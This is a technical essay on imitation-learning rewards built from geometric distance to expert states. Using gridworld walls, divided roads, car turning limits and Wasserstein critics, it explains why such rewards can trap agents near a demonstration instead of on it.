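The steepness of the reward also matters. With $\exp(-3d)$ instead of $\exp(-d)$, the agent earns only 0.05 per step by staying beside the wall. At a discount factor of 0.9, the wall must then be 15 cells high, instead of 6, for staying to be the best choice. But a steeper reward makes the signal far from the demonstration even weaker.

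### When the better route is there but the learner misses it

Suppose the wall is six cells high and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying now returns 36.8 and the detour returns 89.6, so the best policy under the reward is to walk round the wall. An agent can still end up staying, because a learning algorithm doesn't have the table of rewards in advance and can only learn from what the agent has tried.

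The first eleven steps of the detour earn less than staying, the twelfth earns the same, and the thirteenth is the first to earn more. An agent that climbs three cells and turns back, or crosses the gap and stops halfway down, does worse than one that never moved. Even an agent that makes no mistakes needs 18 steps before its total reward exceeds that of an agent that stays. Failed attempts therefore tend to teach the agent to leave the starting cell less often, which makes a successful attempt rarer.

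An agent that acts at random is unlikely to reach the goal quickly. If it picks each of its five actions with equal probability, the chance that its first 13 actions are exactly the right ones is about 1 in 1.2 billion. Routes with a few wasted steps also reach the goal, so its actual chance of getting there is better than that, but it falls quickly as the wall gets higher.

Starting positions can make a large difference. If some episodes start on the goal's side of the wall or next to the gap, the agent collects the high rewards without first finding the detour. The critic's value estimates can then spread back around the wall, one cell at a time. Chiang and colleagues trained from uniform starting positions, so their L2 agent had this advantage and still got stuck. This makes it more likely that staying above the goal was the best policy under the reward, or close to it, but we can't be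 sure without the formula and the discount factor.

The way episodes end could also explain why the agent stays behind the wall. Suppose the episode in the worked example stops as soon as the agent enters the goal. Even without a wall, stepping into the goal then returns 1, while staying next to it returns 3.68 at a discount factor of 0.9. Any reward that is positive near the goal can cause an agent to stay nearby instead of entering. Chiang and colleagues count the steps an agent takes to reach the goal, so their episodes may well have ended there.

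The agent with the basic reward is some evidence against this explanation. If reaching the goal ended the episode, then one cell before the goal this agent could have earned 1 by finishing, or about 4.7 at the same discount factor by stepping back and forth along the expert's path. It learned to reach the goal anyway. Training the L2 agent on the same grid without barriers would be a more direct test, but the comparison doesn't include that run.

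### When the reward is flat

An agent can also fail to get round a wall because the reward doesn't indicate which way to go. Suppose a corridor has two rows of 21 cells, separated by a wall that is open only at the right-hand end. The expert walks along the lower row, and the agent starts in the middle of the upper one. Every cell in the upper row is at distance 1 from the expert state directly below it, so the agent earns a reward of 0.37 whether it moves left, moves right or stays.

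An agent that moves left or right at random, and stays put when it bumps into the closed end, needs 310 steps on average to reach the cell beside the opening, which is only ten cells away. This is slow, but the agent isn't trapped, because it gives up nothing by moving along the corridor. The left side of the condition is therefore zero, and walking to the opening is always worthwhile. The difficulty is the same as with a sparse reward, and more practice solves it.

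### Mazes scored by distance to the goal

Researchers in evolutionary computation studied the same problem before imitation rewards of this kind existed. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested it with simulated robots in a maze. A neural network steers each robot, using six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT repeatedly tests a population of networks and lets the highest-scoring ones reproduce with random changes. The score, or fitness, is a constant minus the robot's straight-line distance to the goal at the end of its run.

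Lehman and Stanley compared this fitness score with random scores and with novelty search, which ignored the goal and gave a robot a high score for ending its run far from where other robots had ended theirs. They used two enclosed maps with dead ends that lead towards the goal. On the medium map, a robot can beat the score of a dead end by going partway along the correct route. On the hard map, the search must first go through areas with much lower fitness. They also tested a version of the hard map with two walls removed, so robots could leave the maze. The table gives the number of runs in which at least one robot reached the goal.

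| Map | Distance to goal | Random scores | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, two walls removed | 2 of 100 | not tested | 5 of 100 |

On the hard map, the distance score was no more useful than random scores. On the medium map it always worked eventually, but it took 56,334 robot trials on average, compared with 18,274 for novelty search. This difference between the maps fits the idea that a stretch of lower scores becomes a trap only if it is long enough.

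Unlike in the worked example, fitness here depends only on where the robot ends up, so passing through a low-scoring area doesn't reduce it. The goal also has the highest fitness on the map, so staying in a dead end is never optimal. The search fails because a robot that enters the correct corridor but doesn't get through it scores lower than one that drives into a dead end near the goal. Selection removes the lower-scoring robots before their descendants can complete the route.

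Dropping the distance score does not always solve the problem. With two walls removed, novelty search succeeded in only 5 percent of runs, because a robot could always reach a new position by wandering in a slightly different direction outside the maze.

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, found the same kind of failure in reinforcement learning. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation to move a point through a walled maze within 50 steps, or to steer a four-legged robot round a U-shaped maze within 500 steps. At the end of each episode, the agent received a reward of 1 if it had reached the goal, and otherwise minus its straight-line distance to the goal. No agent reached the goal in five runs on each maze. In the point maze, the agents consistently learned to enter a corridor at the top and stay there.

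Reaching the goal gives the highest possible reward here too, so the agents failed to find a policy that would have earned more reward. Trott and colleagues' remedy supports this reading, because it keeps the straight-line distance. It runs two attempts from the same start towards the same goal, and also rewards each for ending far from the other's final position. The algorithm usually leaves the attempt that ended closer to the goal out of the update, unless it succeeded. With this change, the agent found the goal in every run on both mazes.

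Trott and colleagues also varied the length of the detour. In a straight corridor, where distance to the goal is a good guide, their method worked at every length they tried. In the longest U-shaped maze, nearly every position has a lower reward than the dead end, and success depended on carefully choosing the threshold for including the closer attempt. The range of suitable thresholds shrank as the distance formula matched the maze's layout less closely.

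Learning a distance from experience doesn't always remove the problem. *ChronoSRL* (2026) trains an agent to estimate how far it is from a goal in time, and tests it in a maze where the goal lies behind a wall. The learned distance followed the number of steps the agent still needed when training included the method's two geometric terms, but partly followed straight-line distance when they were removed. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that critics using Euclidean distance between learned features had a similar bias and tended to direct the agent towards the wall. Critics built on hyperbolic geometry, which suits branching layouts, did not.

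Straight-line rewards are also still in use for drones. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ScanDreamer*, examined the failures of AirDreamer, a method for flying a simulated quadrotor through unknown buildings and mazes with a depth camera. Part of its reward is the reduction in straight-line distance to the goal at each step. Hovering beside a wall therefore earns nothing from this term, unlike in the worked example, but flying away from the goal to get round the wall has a cost. (Rewarding changes in distance is closely related to potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards without changing which policy is best.)

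AirDreamer reached the goal in 59.6 percent of test flights, but in only 22.9 percent of those where the shortest path was at least twice as long as the straight line. In 53.1 percent of the flights that ran out of time, the drone had closed more than a fifth of the straight-line distance to the goal but less than a fifth of the distance along the shortest path. This is what we'd expect if the reward drew the drone into dead ends. But in 482 of the 527 timeouts, the drone was circling or going back and forth over ground it had already covered, which Gao and colleagues link to its poor memory of the layout.

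They then replaced the straight-line term with progress along the shortest path through the map the drone had built so far, and left the rest of AirDreamer unchanged. Success fell from 59.6 to 51.6 percent. They hypothesize that the drone's networks also need the map as an input. Whenever the drone discovers a wall, the shortest path changes and so does the reward, but a network without the map has no information about the cause. When the networks received the map and used it in simulated practice flights, success rose to 90.3 percent with the same kind of reward.

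## Cars, lanes and directions of travel

On a highway, a car can move forward freely, but moving backward at speed is dangerous or impossible. Chiang and colleagues use this example to show that geometric distance can mislead even without a barrier, because it is the same in both directions. Suppose the expert leaves the highway at an exit, and one learner is 20 metres before the exit while another is 20 metres past it. Both are equally far from the exit. If both are travelling at 30 metres per second, the first reaches it in 0.7 seconds. The second needs 75 metres to stop, if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and then has to reverse 95 metres along the highway to get back to the exit.

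The highway example concerns only direction, and Chiang and colleagues give no numbers for it. The figures above and the three calculations below are illustrations that do not come from their paper.

### Across the median

A divided road is the closest counterpart to the gridworld's wall. Suppose the demonstration starts at a point in the eastbound lanes. One learner is in the correct lane, 50 metres short of that point, and another is directly opposite it on the westbound side, 7 metres away across the median. If the reward is $\exp(-d/10)$, where $d$ is the Euclidean distance in metres, the first learner gets 0.007 and the second gets 0.50.

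At 30 metres per second, the learner in the correct lane reaches the expert state in 1.7 seconds. If the nearest place to turn round is 2 kilometres away, the learner across the median has to drive 4 kilometres, which takes 133 seconds, or 1,333 steps at ten steps per second. With a discount factor of 0.99, stopping on the wrong side has the higher return whenever the way round takes more than about 70 steps, by the approximation used for the gridworld. The way round here is far longer than that, so the spot across the median is a trapping state.

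The two learners face opposite ways, so an obvious repair is to add heading to the features. Programmers usually enter it as a sine and a cosine, which avoids a jump between 359 and 0 degrees. Opposite headings then differ by 2, and the distance across the median rises from 7 to

$$\sqrt{7^2 + 2^2} \approx 7.28.$$

This is still far less than 50. To reverse the ranking, we'd have to multiply the heading features by about 25.

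Standardising the features can do this automatically. Suppose the expert drove a loop through a city, with a standard deviation of 300 metres in each map coordinate and about 0.71 in the sine and cosine of its heading. The learner across the median is now at a distance of 2.83 from the expert, almost all of it from heading, and the learner 50 metres behind is at 0.17. The ranking is right, but a heading error of 4 degrees now counts as much as a position error of 30 metres, so the reward barely changes with the car's lane. Heading also doesn't help when a car drives against the traffic on the far side, because it faces the same way as the expert. Its standardised distance is 0.02, so it again ranks above the car 50 metres behind in the correct lane.

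### Changing lanes

Since a car can't move sideways, the simplest lane change consists of two equal arcs, one turning towards the new lane and one turning back. If each arc has radius $R$ and turns the car through an angle $\varphi$, the car moves sideways by $w = 2R(1-\cos\varphi)$ and forward by $L = 2R\sin\varphi$. Eliminating the angle gives

$$L = \sqrt{4Rw - w^2}.$$

For a lane 3.5 metres wide and a turning radius of 6 metres, roughly the tightest an ordinary car can manage, the forward distance $L$ needed to change lanes is 8.5 metres. At higher speeds, grip and comfort limit how tightly the car can turn. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that limits its sideways acceleration to 3 metres per second squared needs a radius of at least $30^2/3 = 300$ metres, which makes $L$ about 65 metres. It can reach a spot 65 metres ahead in the next lane in 2.2 seconds, but it cannot reach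 the spot directly alongside, 3.5 metres away, by such a lane change.

This mismatch is usually harmless for an imitation reward. If the expert drove in the next lane, the learner can head for an expert state 65 metres further on instead of the one beside it. It gets closer to the nearest expert state throughout the lane change, so the reward never drops. Comparing the learner with the expert's position at the same moment makes little difference, because the two arcs of the lane change are only about 13 centimetres longer than the straight line the expert drives in that time. The learner can get trapped only if something separates the lanes, such as a row of posts between the main road and an exit lane.

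### One metre behind

The last case has a car that can only drive forward, with a turning radius of 6 metres. The expert state is 1 metre behind it, with the same heading. Lester Dubins proved in 1957 that the shortest path for such a car consists of at most three pieces, each a straight line or an arc of the tightest radius. This leaves six types of path to check. The shortest here is a half circle, 1 metre straight back the way the car came, and another half circle:

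$$2\pi \times 6 + 1 \approx 38.7 \text{ metres}.$$

An expert state 1 metre ahead is at the same geometric distance, but the car can reach it by driving 1 metre. The manoeuvre also needs a space more than 12 metres wide, so on a narrow street the car would have to drive round the block.

If the car is allowed to reverse, it can reach the state 1 metre behind it by driving 1 metre. Reaching a state 1 metre to the side still requires a manoeuvre, such as driving two arcs forward and then reversing in a straight line, a total of about 9.7 metres.

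### Close to the expert's path, but off the road

Driving research offers much evidence on geometric closeness because many papers score driving models by it. In an open-loop test, the model receives a recorded moment and predicts the car's positions over the next few seconds. Its score is the displacement error, the Euclidean distance between the predicted positions and those the human driver reached. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so its errors affect the situations it faces next.

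In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) added a second open-loop score, the rate at which predicted trajectories hit the edge of the road. They computed it for several models on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. The table gives averages over predictions 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead.

| Model | Displacement error | Road-edge collisions |
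|---|---|---|
| Continue straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| UniAD, without the car's own speed and motion as input | 1.03 m | 1.93% |
| BEV-Planner | 0.55 m | 4.26% |
| BEV-Planner, also trained to recognise the map | 0.96 m | 2.60% |

A rule that ignores the road matched the human drivers' paths more closely than UniAD, a camera-based model, but hit the road edge more than four times as often. Training BEV-Planner to recognise the map increased its displacement error by three quarters but cut its road-edge collisions by more than a third. Li and colleagues found that 73.9 percent of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is a good prediction, so an average over all scenes gives little weight to bends.

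The two scores can improve together. When UniAD also received the car's speed and motion, its displacement error fell to 0.46 metres and its road-edge collisions fell to 1.59 percent. The road-edge score has limits, because a model that predicts standing still rarely hits anything. Some marked edges are also passable, and human drivers sometimes cross them. Still, the table shows that a model with a small displacement error can leave the road.

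A closed-loop result suggests the same thing. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) compared the plans that a model called VaVAM made during simulated drives. Plans from drives that ended in a collision were a median of 1.2 metres from the human path, compared with 2.0 metres for plans from completed drives. Part of the difference may arise because a collision ends the drive before the car has time to drift far.

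Their main experiment avoids that problem. They kept the end of each plan fixed and smoothed the points in between so that the car could follow them. Before smoothing, 44 percent of VaVAM's planned points broke a limit on turning, acceleration or jerk; afterwards, none did. The plans' average displacement error changed by only 3 centimetres, but the driving score rose from 23.1 to 39.6. For UniAD, smoothing moved the plans 3 centimetres further from the human path, yet the score rose from 27.8 to 37.3. Displacement error therefore did not measure whether the plans met the car's action constraints, which strongly affected the driving score.

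A small difference in heading can also matter. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested driving models on 269 turns at junctions, in simulators built from real recordings. For turns that a model normally completed, they disturbed the car as it entered the junction. Rotating the car 4 degrees towards the inside of the turn made one model fail 3 of 17 turns and another fail 5 of 27. A third model failed 14 of 44 turns after a rotation towards the outside. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused 1 failure in 176 runs.

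If position is measured in metres and heading is represented by its sine and cosine, the 4-degree rotation is a distance of 0.07 and the sideways shift is a distance of 0.05, so a distance-based reward would treat them as nearly equal. But a car that doesn't correct the rotation is 70 centimetres off its line after 10 metres. Gao and colleagues also rotated the plans of failing models to cancel the car's heading error, which rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotating them by the same amount in a random direction rescued 3. Among the six published models they tested, the car left the road in 38 to 48 percent of failed turns, depending on the simulator.

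Other traffic can also make similar states require different actions. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The car can go if the oncoming vehicle slows down, but has to wait if that vehicle is slightly faster.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several reasons besides the distance formula why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. An open-loop test uses only the states that the expert reached, it can penalise a manoeuvre that is different but equally good, and it leaves out the controller that turns a plan into steering. Prior work reviewed in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no reliable correlation between displacement error and closed-loop scores. The composite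 score of the NAVSIM benchmark, which includes progress along the route and collisions, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop scores. That figure comes from only eight methods, but it suggests that open-loop testing can be useful with the right score.

### Training a car on distance to a recorded drive

All this evidence concerns Euclidean distance as a test score. *DriveMLP* uses it as a reward, and the result was a good driver. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained a small network by reinforcement learning on about 270,000 recorded scenes of 15 seconds each. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. At each step, the reward compared the learner with the expert at the same moment:

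$$r_t = 0.7\exp\left(-\frac{\delta_t}{3\kappa_t}\right) + 0.3\exp\left(-\frac{|v_t - v^e_t|}{4}\right).$$

$\delta_t$ is the Euclidean distance between the two positions in metres, $\kappa_t$ is how far the expert moved since the last step, and $v_t$ and $v^e_t$ are the two speeds. Dividing by $\kappa_t$ allows larger gaps at higher speeds. The formula adds a small constant to $\kappa_t$ to avoid dividing by zero when the expert stands still.

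On nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded driving in four cities, the learner scored 86.51 when the other vehicles reacted to it. The best earlier imitation planner in the comparison scored 83.31, and behavioural cloning with the same small network scored 32.36. Using the plain distance as a penalty instead of the scaled exponential lowered the learner's score to 47.58.

On a divided road, the formula itself can give a higher reward to a car on the wrong side than to one in the correct lane. Suppose the expert drives at 30 metres per second and the recording has a position every tenth of a second, so $\kappa_t$ is 3 metres. A car that keeps pace with the expert on the wrong side of the median, 7 metres away, gets a reward of 0.62 per step. A car in the correct lane at the correct speed but 50 metres behind gets 0.30.

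Canevaro and colleagues avoid such states by ending the episode, with a reward of −1, when the car leaves the drivable area or hits something. A learner that starts where the expert started would have to cross the median to reach the wrong side, and the episode would end there. It also ends if the learner's speed differs from the expert's by more than 100 percent while the expert is moving at more than 1 metre per second. If speed counts as negative in reverse, this rules out driving backward as well. They then removed these conditions one at a time:

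| Training | Score, other vehicles replay the recording | Score, other vehicles react |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 90.38 | 86.51 |
| Without ending when off the road | 80.76 | 78.67 |
| Without ending at a collision | 80.08 | 79.14 |
| Without ending for a speed difference | 86.92 | 84.11 |

Canevaro and colleagues state that the reward is meaningful only near the expert's trajectory, mainly because the replayed traffic stops making sense once the learner is somewhere else. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the geometry of the road. Even without the off-road condition, the learner did far better than behavioural cloning. A scene lasts only 15 seconds, which gives the learner little time to stray, and the discount factor of 0.7 per one-second action puts most of the weight on rewards in the next three seconds or so. The experiment is good evidence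 that distance to the expert works as a reward close to the expert's path, but it doesn't test a learner that has to get back from the wrong side of a barrier.

### Penalties for leaving the road

The most common addition to a driving reward is a penalty for collisions and leaving the road. In *Physics-informed Imitative Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Driving* (2024), the agent gets a reward of 1 when it is within 0.2 metres of the expert's recorded position and 0 otherwise, with −2 for leaving the road and −10 for a collision. Both learners on the divided road would get 0, so the narrow threshold removes the false ranking, but it makes the reward sparse again. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) keeps a dense reward, the negative mean squared distance between the agent's planned trajectory and an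 expert-like one, and adds large penalties for collisions and for leaving the road or the route.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty that starts when the car is 1 metre inside the road edge. If $e$ is the distance to the nearest edge in metres, negative while the car is on the road, the reward is $-1 - e$, limited to between −2 and 0. A car 3 metres inside the edge gets 0, a car 0.4 metres inside gets −0.6, and a car 1 metre or more outside gets −2. A similar term penalises coming within 1 metre of another vehicle. The paper combines these penalties with behavioural cloning instead of a distance-based imitation reward. Trained on human driving in San Francisco, the combination had 38 percent fewer failures than imitation alone in the most difficult scenes.

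An off-road penalty discourages a car from crossing a median, but it doesn't change how the distance-based reward ranks the states on either side. The penalty returns to zero once the car is well inside the far carriageway, because it is on a road again, and crossing back would incur the same penalty a second time. A penalty for leaving the route is more useful because it can apply for as long as the car is on the wrong side.

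Penalising only one hazard can also push the car into another. UniAD has an optional last step that moves its planned path away from other road users. Li and colleagues found that this step reduced predicted collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 percent but raised road-edge collisions from 1.72 to 7.83 percent, because it didn't account for road edges.

Ending the episode when the agent leaves the road avoids the question of what it should do next. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023) does this because a real car that left the road might have hit a divider and been unable to drive on. The simulator didn't model dividers or rough ground, so continuing would have trained the agent on impossible recoveries. In early experiments, continuing also slowed training, because the untrained agent left the road early and could not get back.

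### Measuring along the road

Another approach is to replace map coordinates with lane-based ones, often called Frenet coordinates, which give the car's position along a route and its sideways offset from it. If the two arms of a hairpin bend are 20 metres apart but have 300 metres of road between them, cars on opposite arms are about 300 metres apart in lane-based coordinates, as long as the program assigns each car to the correct arm. Lane-based coordinates alone don't help on the divided road, where the car across the median is offset 7 metres sideways from the expert's lane and 0 metres along it, so its Euclidean distance is still 7 metres.

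*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines lane-based coordinates with limits on what the car can do. It uses no reward. The driving policy makes its own mistakes in simulation, and a program with access to the map computes a path back to the route for the policy to copy. The program computes returns lasting 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds and selects the shortest that keeps sideways acceleration within 4 metres per second squared. A car 3.5 metres off a straight route and parallel to it would need about 5.1 metres per second squared to return in 2 seconds, and about 3.2 to return in 2.5. The program would therefore select 2.5 seconds, in which a car moving at 30 metres per second covers 75 metres of road. The program gives no target to a car more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off the route, so the learner across the median would get no instruction to drive straight back.

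For states without such a target, Lao Siji's training penalises plans that come within 0.3 metres of a road edge or another vehicle. In one round of training, it also penalises plans that enter oncoming lanes or lanes off the route. The penalty can only shift a plan sideways, so the policy can't avoid it by slowing down. The penalty improved a policy trained without the return paths, but made no measurable difference to one trained with them. In this system, at least, showing the car a feasible way back helped more than penalising bad positions.

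A reward can also use distance along the route. Lu and colleagues project the car's position onto the route and measure the length from the start, but only to evaluate the policy. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) bases its reward on progress along the route. Factors between 0.1 and 1 reduce the reward when the car strays from the route or is out of line with its lane. A collision or a departure of more than half a metre from the drivable area sets the return for the whole 3.2-second stretch to −5. Moving backward counts as zero progress, so forward and backward movement no longer have the same value, as they did in Chiang and colleagues' highway example.

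Route distance still doesn't account for the car's turning circle. This matters most in parking, where a car a metre from its target may need several moves to get there. *Learning Reliable Parking Policies via Offline Reinforcement Learning with Quantized Action Representations* (2026) therefore scores each short manoeuvre by the length and smoothness of the complete path it would be part of. An optimisation program plans the rest of that path, from where the manoeuvre ends to the target position. A manoeuvre that ends beside the parking space at an awkward angle can then score worse than one that ends further away but lined up with the space.

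## The argument, premise by premise

The gridworld and the divided road are two cases of one general argument, which has five premises:

1. The agent's reward depends on its state only through the geometric distance to expert states.
2. This distance does not depend on the environment dynamics.
3. Some states are geometrically close to the demonstration but many steps away from it, or have no route to it at all.
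4. The agent starts in such a state or enters one.
5. The agent maximises its return.

The conclusion is that the agent may stay close to the demonstration instead of joining it. Whether it does depends on the dynamics, which still affect the return by determining which rewards the agent can collect. As in the gridworld, staying is best only if the way back passes through lower rewards for long enough.

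If the reward depends only on geometric distance, building a wall beside the expert's path doesn't change the reward of any cell. The cell across the wall has the same reward as it did when the goal was one step away. Few people would dispute that walls and one-way moves separate nearby states. The serious objections are to the other premises, or to the inference from the premises to the conclusion.

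### When the agent can copy the expert

The Wasserstein distance between two occupancies is zero exactly when they are equal, provided the ground metric is zero only between identical states. Euclidean distance meets this condition, but cosine distance on raw coordinates does not. If the agent can visit the same states as the expert in the same proportions, then copying the expert is the best policy under Euclidean distance, step distance or any other such metric, with or without a wall.

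This objection is correct as far as it goes. Its limits show up in the way that Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, write down the matching problem. They minimise the transport cost under two groups of constraints. One group makes the transport plan move all the mass. The other admits only occupancies that some policy can produce:

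$$\rho(s') = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $\rho(s,a)$ is the occupancy of a state and action together. The transition function $P$ appears in this constraint but not in the transport cost, and the ground metric appears in the cost but not here. So the dynamics determine which occupancies are available, and the metric ranks them. If the expert's occupancy is available, it comes first under every metric. Otherwise the metric decides which near miss counts as best.

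Because of the term $(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')$, an agent that always starts in a given state has an occupancy of at least $1-\gamma$ there. If the expert never visited that state, the agent cannot match the expert's occupancy exactly. Chiang and colleagues' goal includes this case, since they want a policy that returns to the demonstration from a different initial state.

For example, suppose that in the gridworld with the six-cell wall, the expert stays at the goal once it gets there, the agent starts across the wall, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table compares two of the agent's policies by their Wasserstein distance from the expert.

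| Ground metric | Stay beside the wall | Walk round to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1.29 | 2.44 |
| Step distance | 13.29 | 6.58 |

Neither policy matches the expert, and the two metrics rank them in opposite orders. Under the Euclidean metric, no policy that starts in this cell does better than staying there. But with a discount factor of 0.99, walking round the wall is better than staying under the Euclidean metric too (0.42 against 1.03, where lower is better), because the agent then spends most of its discounted time at the goal.

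Near misses are also normal when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. Optimal Transport Reward, an earlier method, labels the recorded states with a transport reward similar to ROT's and then trains a policy on them. Yan and colleagues tested this method on simulated robots with cosine and Euclidean distance, and the choice of distance had a large effect on the results. As in the OOPS comparison, both distances are geometric, so the experiment doesn't test how much accounting for the dynamics would help.

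### When a network learns the reward

Many imitation methods train a neural network, usually called a critic or discriminator, to score the expert's states higher than the agent's. They base the agent's reward on this score instead of applying a distance formula to the agent's state. The network could in principle learn to give low scores to states on the wrong side of a wall. Whether it can do so in practice depends on how training restricts it.

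Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known method of this kind, trains the network as a classifier and doesn't limit how sharply its output changes from one state to the next. Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019) show in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* that GAIL corresponds to a transport problem in which every pair of states has the same constant cost. That cost doesn't depend on geometric distance, so the argument doesn't apply to GAIL. The drawback is that GAIL's measure of difference provides little information when the agent and the expert share no states.

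Wasserstein critics avoid this drawback by bringing a distance back in. They use the dual form of the Wasserstein distance, which Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved equal to the primal form:

$$W_1(\rho_E, \rho_\pi) = \sup_{f}\;\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho_E}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho_\pi}[f(x)]\right), \qquad |f(x) - f(y)| \le d(x,y) \text{ for all } x, y.$$

Here $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the occupancies of the expert and the agent, and $f$ is the critic. The condition on the right makes $f$ 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them. Without this condition, the critic could raise the expert's scores without limit. The ground metric $d$ now appears only in this condition.

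Xiao and colleagues connect the formula to imitation through a contest. An adversary picks the reward function that most favours the expert over the agent, and the agent then tries to close the gap. If the adversary can pick any 1-Lipschitz reward, the largest gap is the Wasserstein distance between the agent's occupancy and the expert's. The agent's best policy therefore minimises this distance, apart from a bonus for acting randomly. The optimal critic serves as the reward.

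Now take two points on opposite sides of a wall of width $w$, each touching it. If $d$ is Euclidean distance, then

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le \lVert x - y\rVert_2 = w.$$

The critic's scores on the two sides can't differ by more than the width of the wall, however long it trains. Suppose the wall is 10 centimetres thick and its nearest opening is 10 metres away. With positions in metres, an agent that has walked the 20 metres round the wall scores at most 0.1 more per step than it did at the start. On the way, its score can fall by as much as 10. If $d$ were instead the length of the shortest open route, the scores on the two sides could differ by about 20.

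A critic's one advantage over a fixed formula is that it changes during training. If the agent spends more time in a place than the expert did, the critic tends to lower the score there, which might push the agent out of a trap. But training the agent against the critic favours the policy with the smallest Wasserstein distance, and the critic's updates can't change which policy that is. With the six-cell wall and a discount factor of 0.9, it is to stay put.

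### Why the critic's metric is usually Euclidean

Adler and Lunz (2018) point out in *Banach Wasserstein GAN* that the dual formula holds for a very general class of metrics, not just Euclidean distance. (A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains an image generator against a critic, and imitation learning borrowed the technique.) The restriction to Euclidean distance comes from how programmers enforce the Lipschitz condition. Checking all pairs of states is impossible, so they usually add a gradient penalty, which pushes the length of the critic's gradient towards 1 at sampled points.

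In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain how this affects imitation. A gradient measures how much $f$ changes per unit of Euclidean distance, so limiting the gradient makes Euclidean distance the ground metric, even if nobody chose it. In their example, state B is closer than state A to an expert state C, but C can be reached from A and not from B. They criticise earlier methods that use the dual form for overlooking this problem.

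The proof that a gradient limit implies the Lipschitz condition shows where the wall drops out. Draw a straight line from $y$ to $x$ and follow the critic's value along it, with $g(t) = f(y + t(x-y))$ for $t$ from 0 to 1. The chain rule gives

$$|g'(t)| = |\nabla f \cdot (x-y)| \le \lVert \nabla f\rVert_2\,\lVert x-y\rVert_2 \le \lVert x-y\rVert_2,$$

so the total change from $y$ to $x$ is at most the length of the line. The line runs straight through the wall, where the agent can never be. The critic is a function of coordinates and has a value there anyway.

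The usual gradient penalty also applies inside the wall. In *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) follow standard practice and sample the penalty's points uniformly along straight lines between the agent's data and the expert's. When the agent and the expert are on opposite sides of the wall, many of these points lie in or near it. If the gradient limit held only in places the agent can occupy, the proof would have to follow a route round the wall, and the bound would be the length of that route.

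Changing the norm doesn't solve the problem. Adler and Lunz extend the gradient penalty from Euclidean length to a large family of other norms, and they prove the Lipschitz bound for all of them with the same straight-line argument. This lets a designer emphasise edges or large-scale structure in images, but every norm still depends only on the difference $x - y$, which is the same whether or not a wall separates the two states.

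The bound describes an ideal critic, but real critics can be far from ideal. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, argue that critics trained with gradient penalties don't meaningfully approximate the Wasserstein distance. The penalty is only a soft constraint, and the critic sees small batches of data and never reaches its optimum between the generator's updates. In their image experiments, closer approximations produced worse images, which they attribute to the Euclidean distance between pixels.

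An imitation critic could similarly violate the Euclidean condition in a useful way, by learning a sharp drop across a wall. The Lipschitz bound therefore doesn't prove that a particular trained agent will get stuck, only that a critic can't both satisfy the condition and reflect a long detour round a thin wall.

### When better features supply the missing information

Another objection is that distance misleads only because it is computed on raw coordinates, and that better features can put the two sides of a wall far apart. The standard reply, which Chiang and colleagues illustrate with the highway, is that Euclidean and cosine distances are symmetric no matter which features are used.

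The reply is correct but limited, because a reward for approaching one fixed target uses the distance in only one direction, from the agent to the target. Suppose the target is the highway exit, and let the single feature $\varphi(s)$ be the number of steps from $s$ to the exit. A car just before the exit gets a small number, and a car just past it gets a large one. The exit gets 0, so $|\varphi(s) - \varphi(\text{exit})|$ equals the step distance. This distance is symmetric, but that doesn't matter here because the reward never uses the reverse direction.

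The same approach works for a reward based on the nearest expert state, if $\varphi(s)$ is the number of steps to the expert state the agent can reach soonest. Wang and colleagues give the general reason, which is that the optimal cost of reaching a single goal can be any function of the state. Quasimetric structure appears only when the goal also varies.

Symmetry limits a distance-based reward when each of two states can be both the agent's position and its target, as happens when a method matches whole trajectories. Suppose an expert drives down a one-way street, passing A and then B one block later. If the transport plan pairs the agent at A with the expert at B, the agent is one block from its match. If it pairs the agent at B with the expert at A, the agent has to drive around, which might take five blocks. A symmetric distance is the same for both pairs, whatever features it uses.

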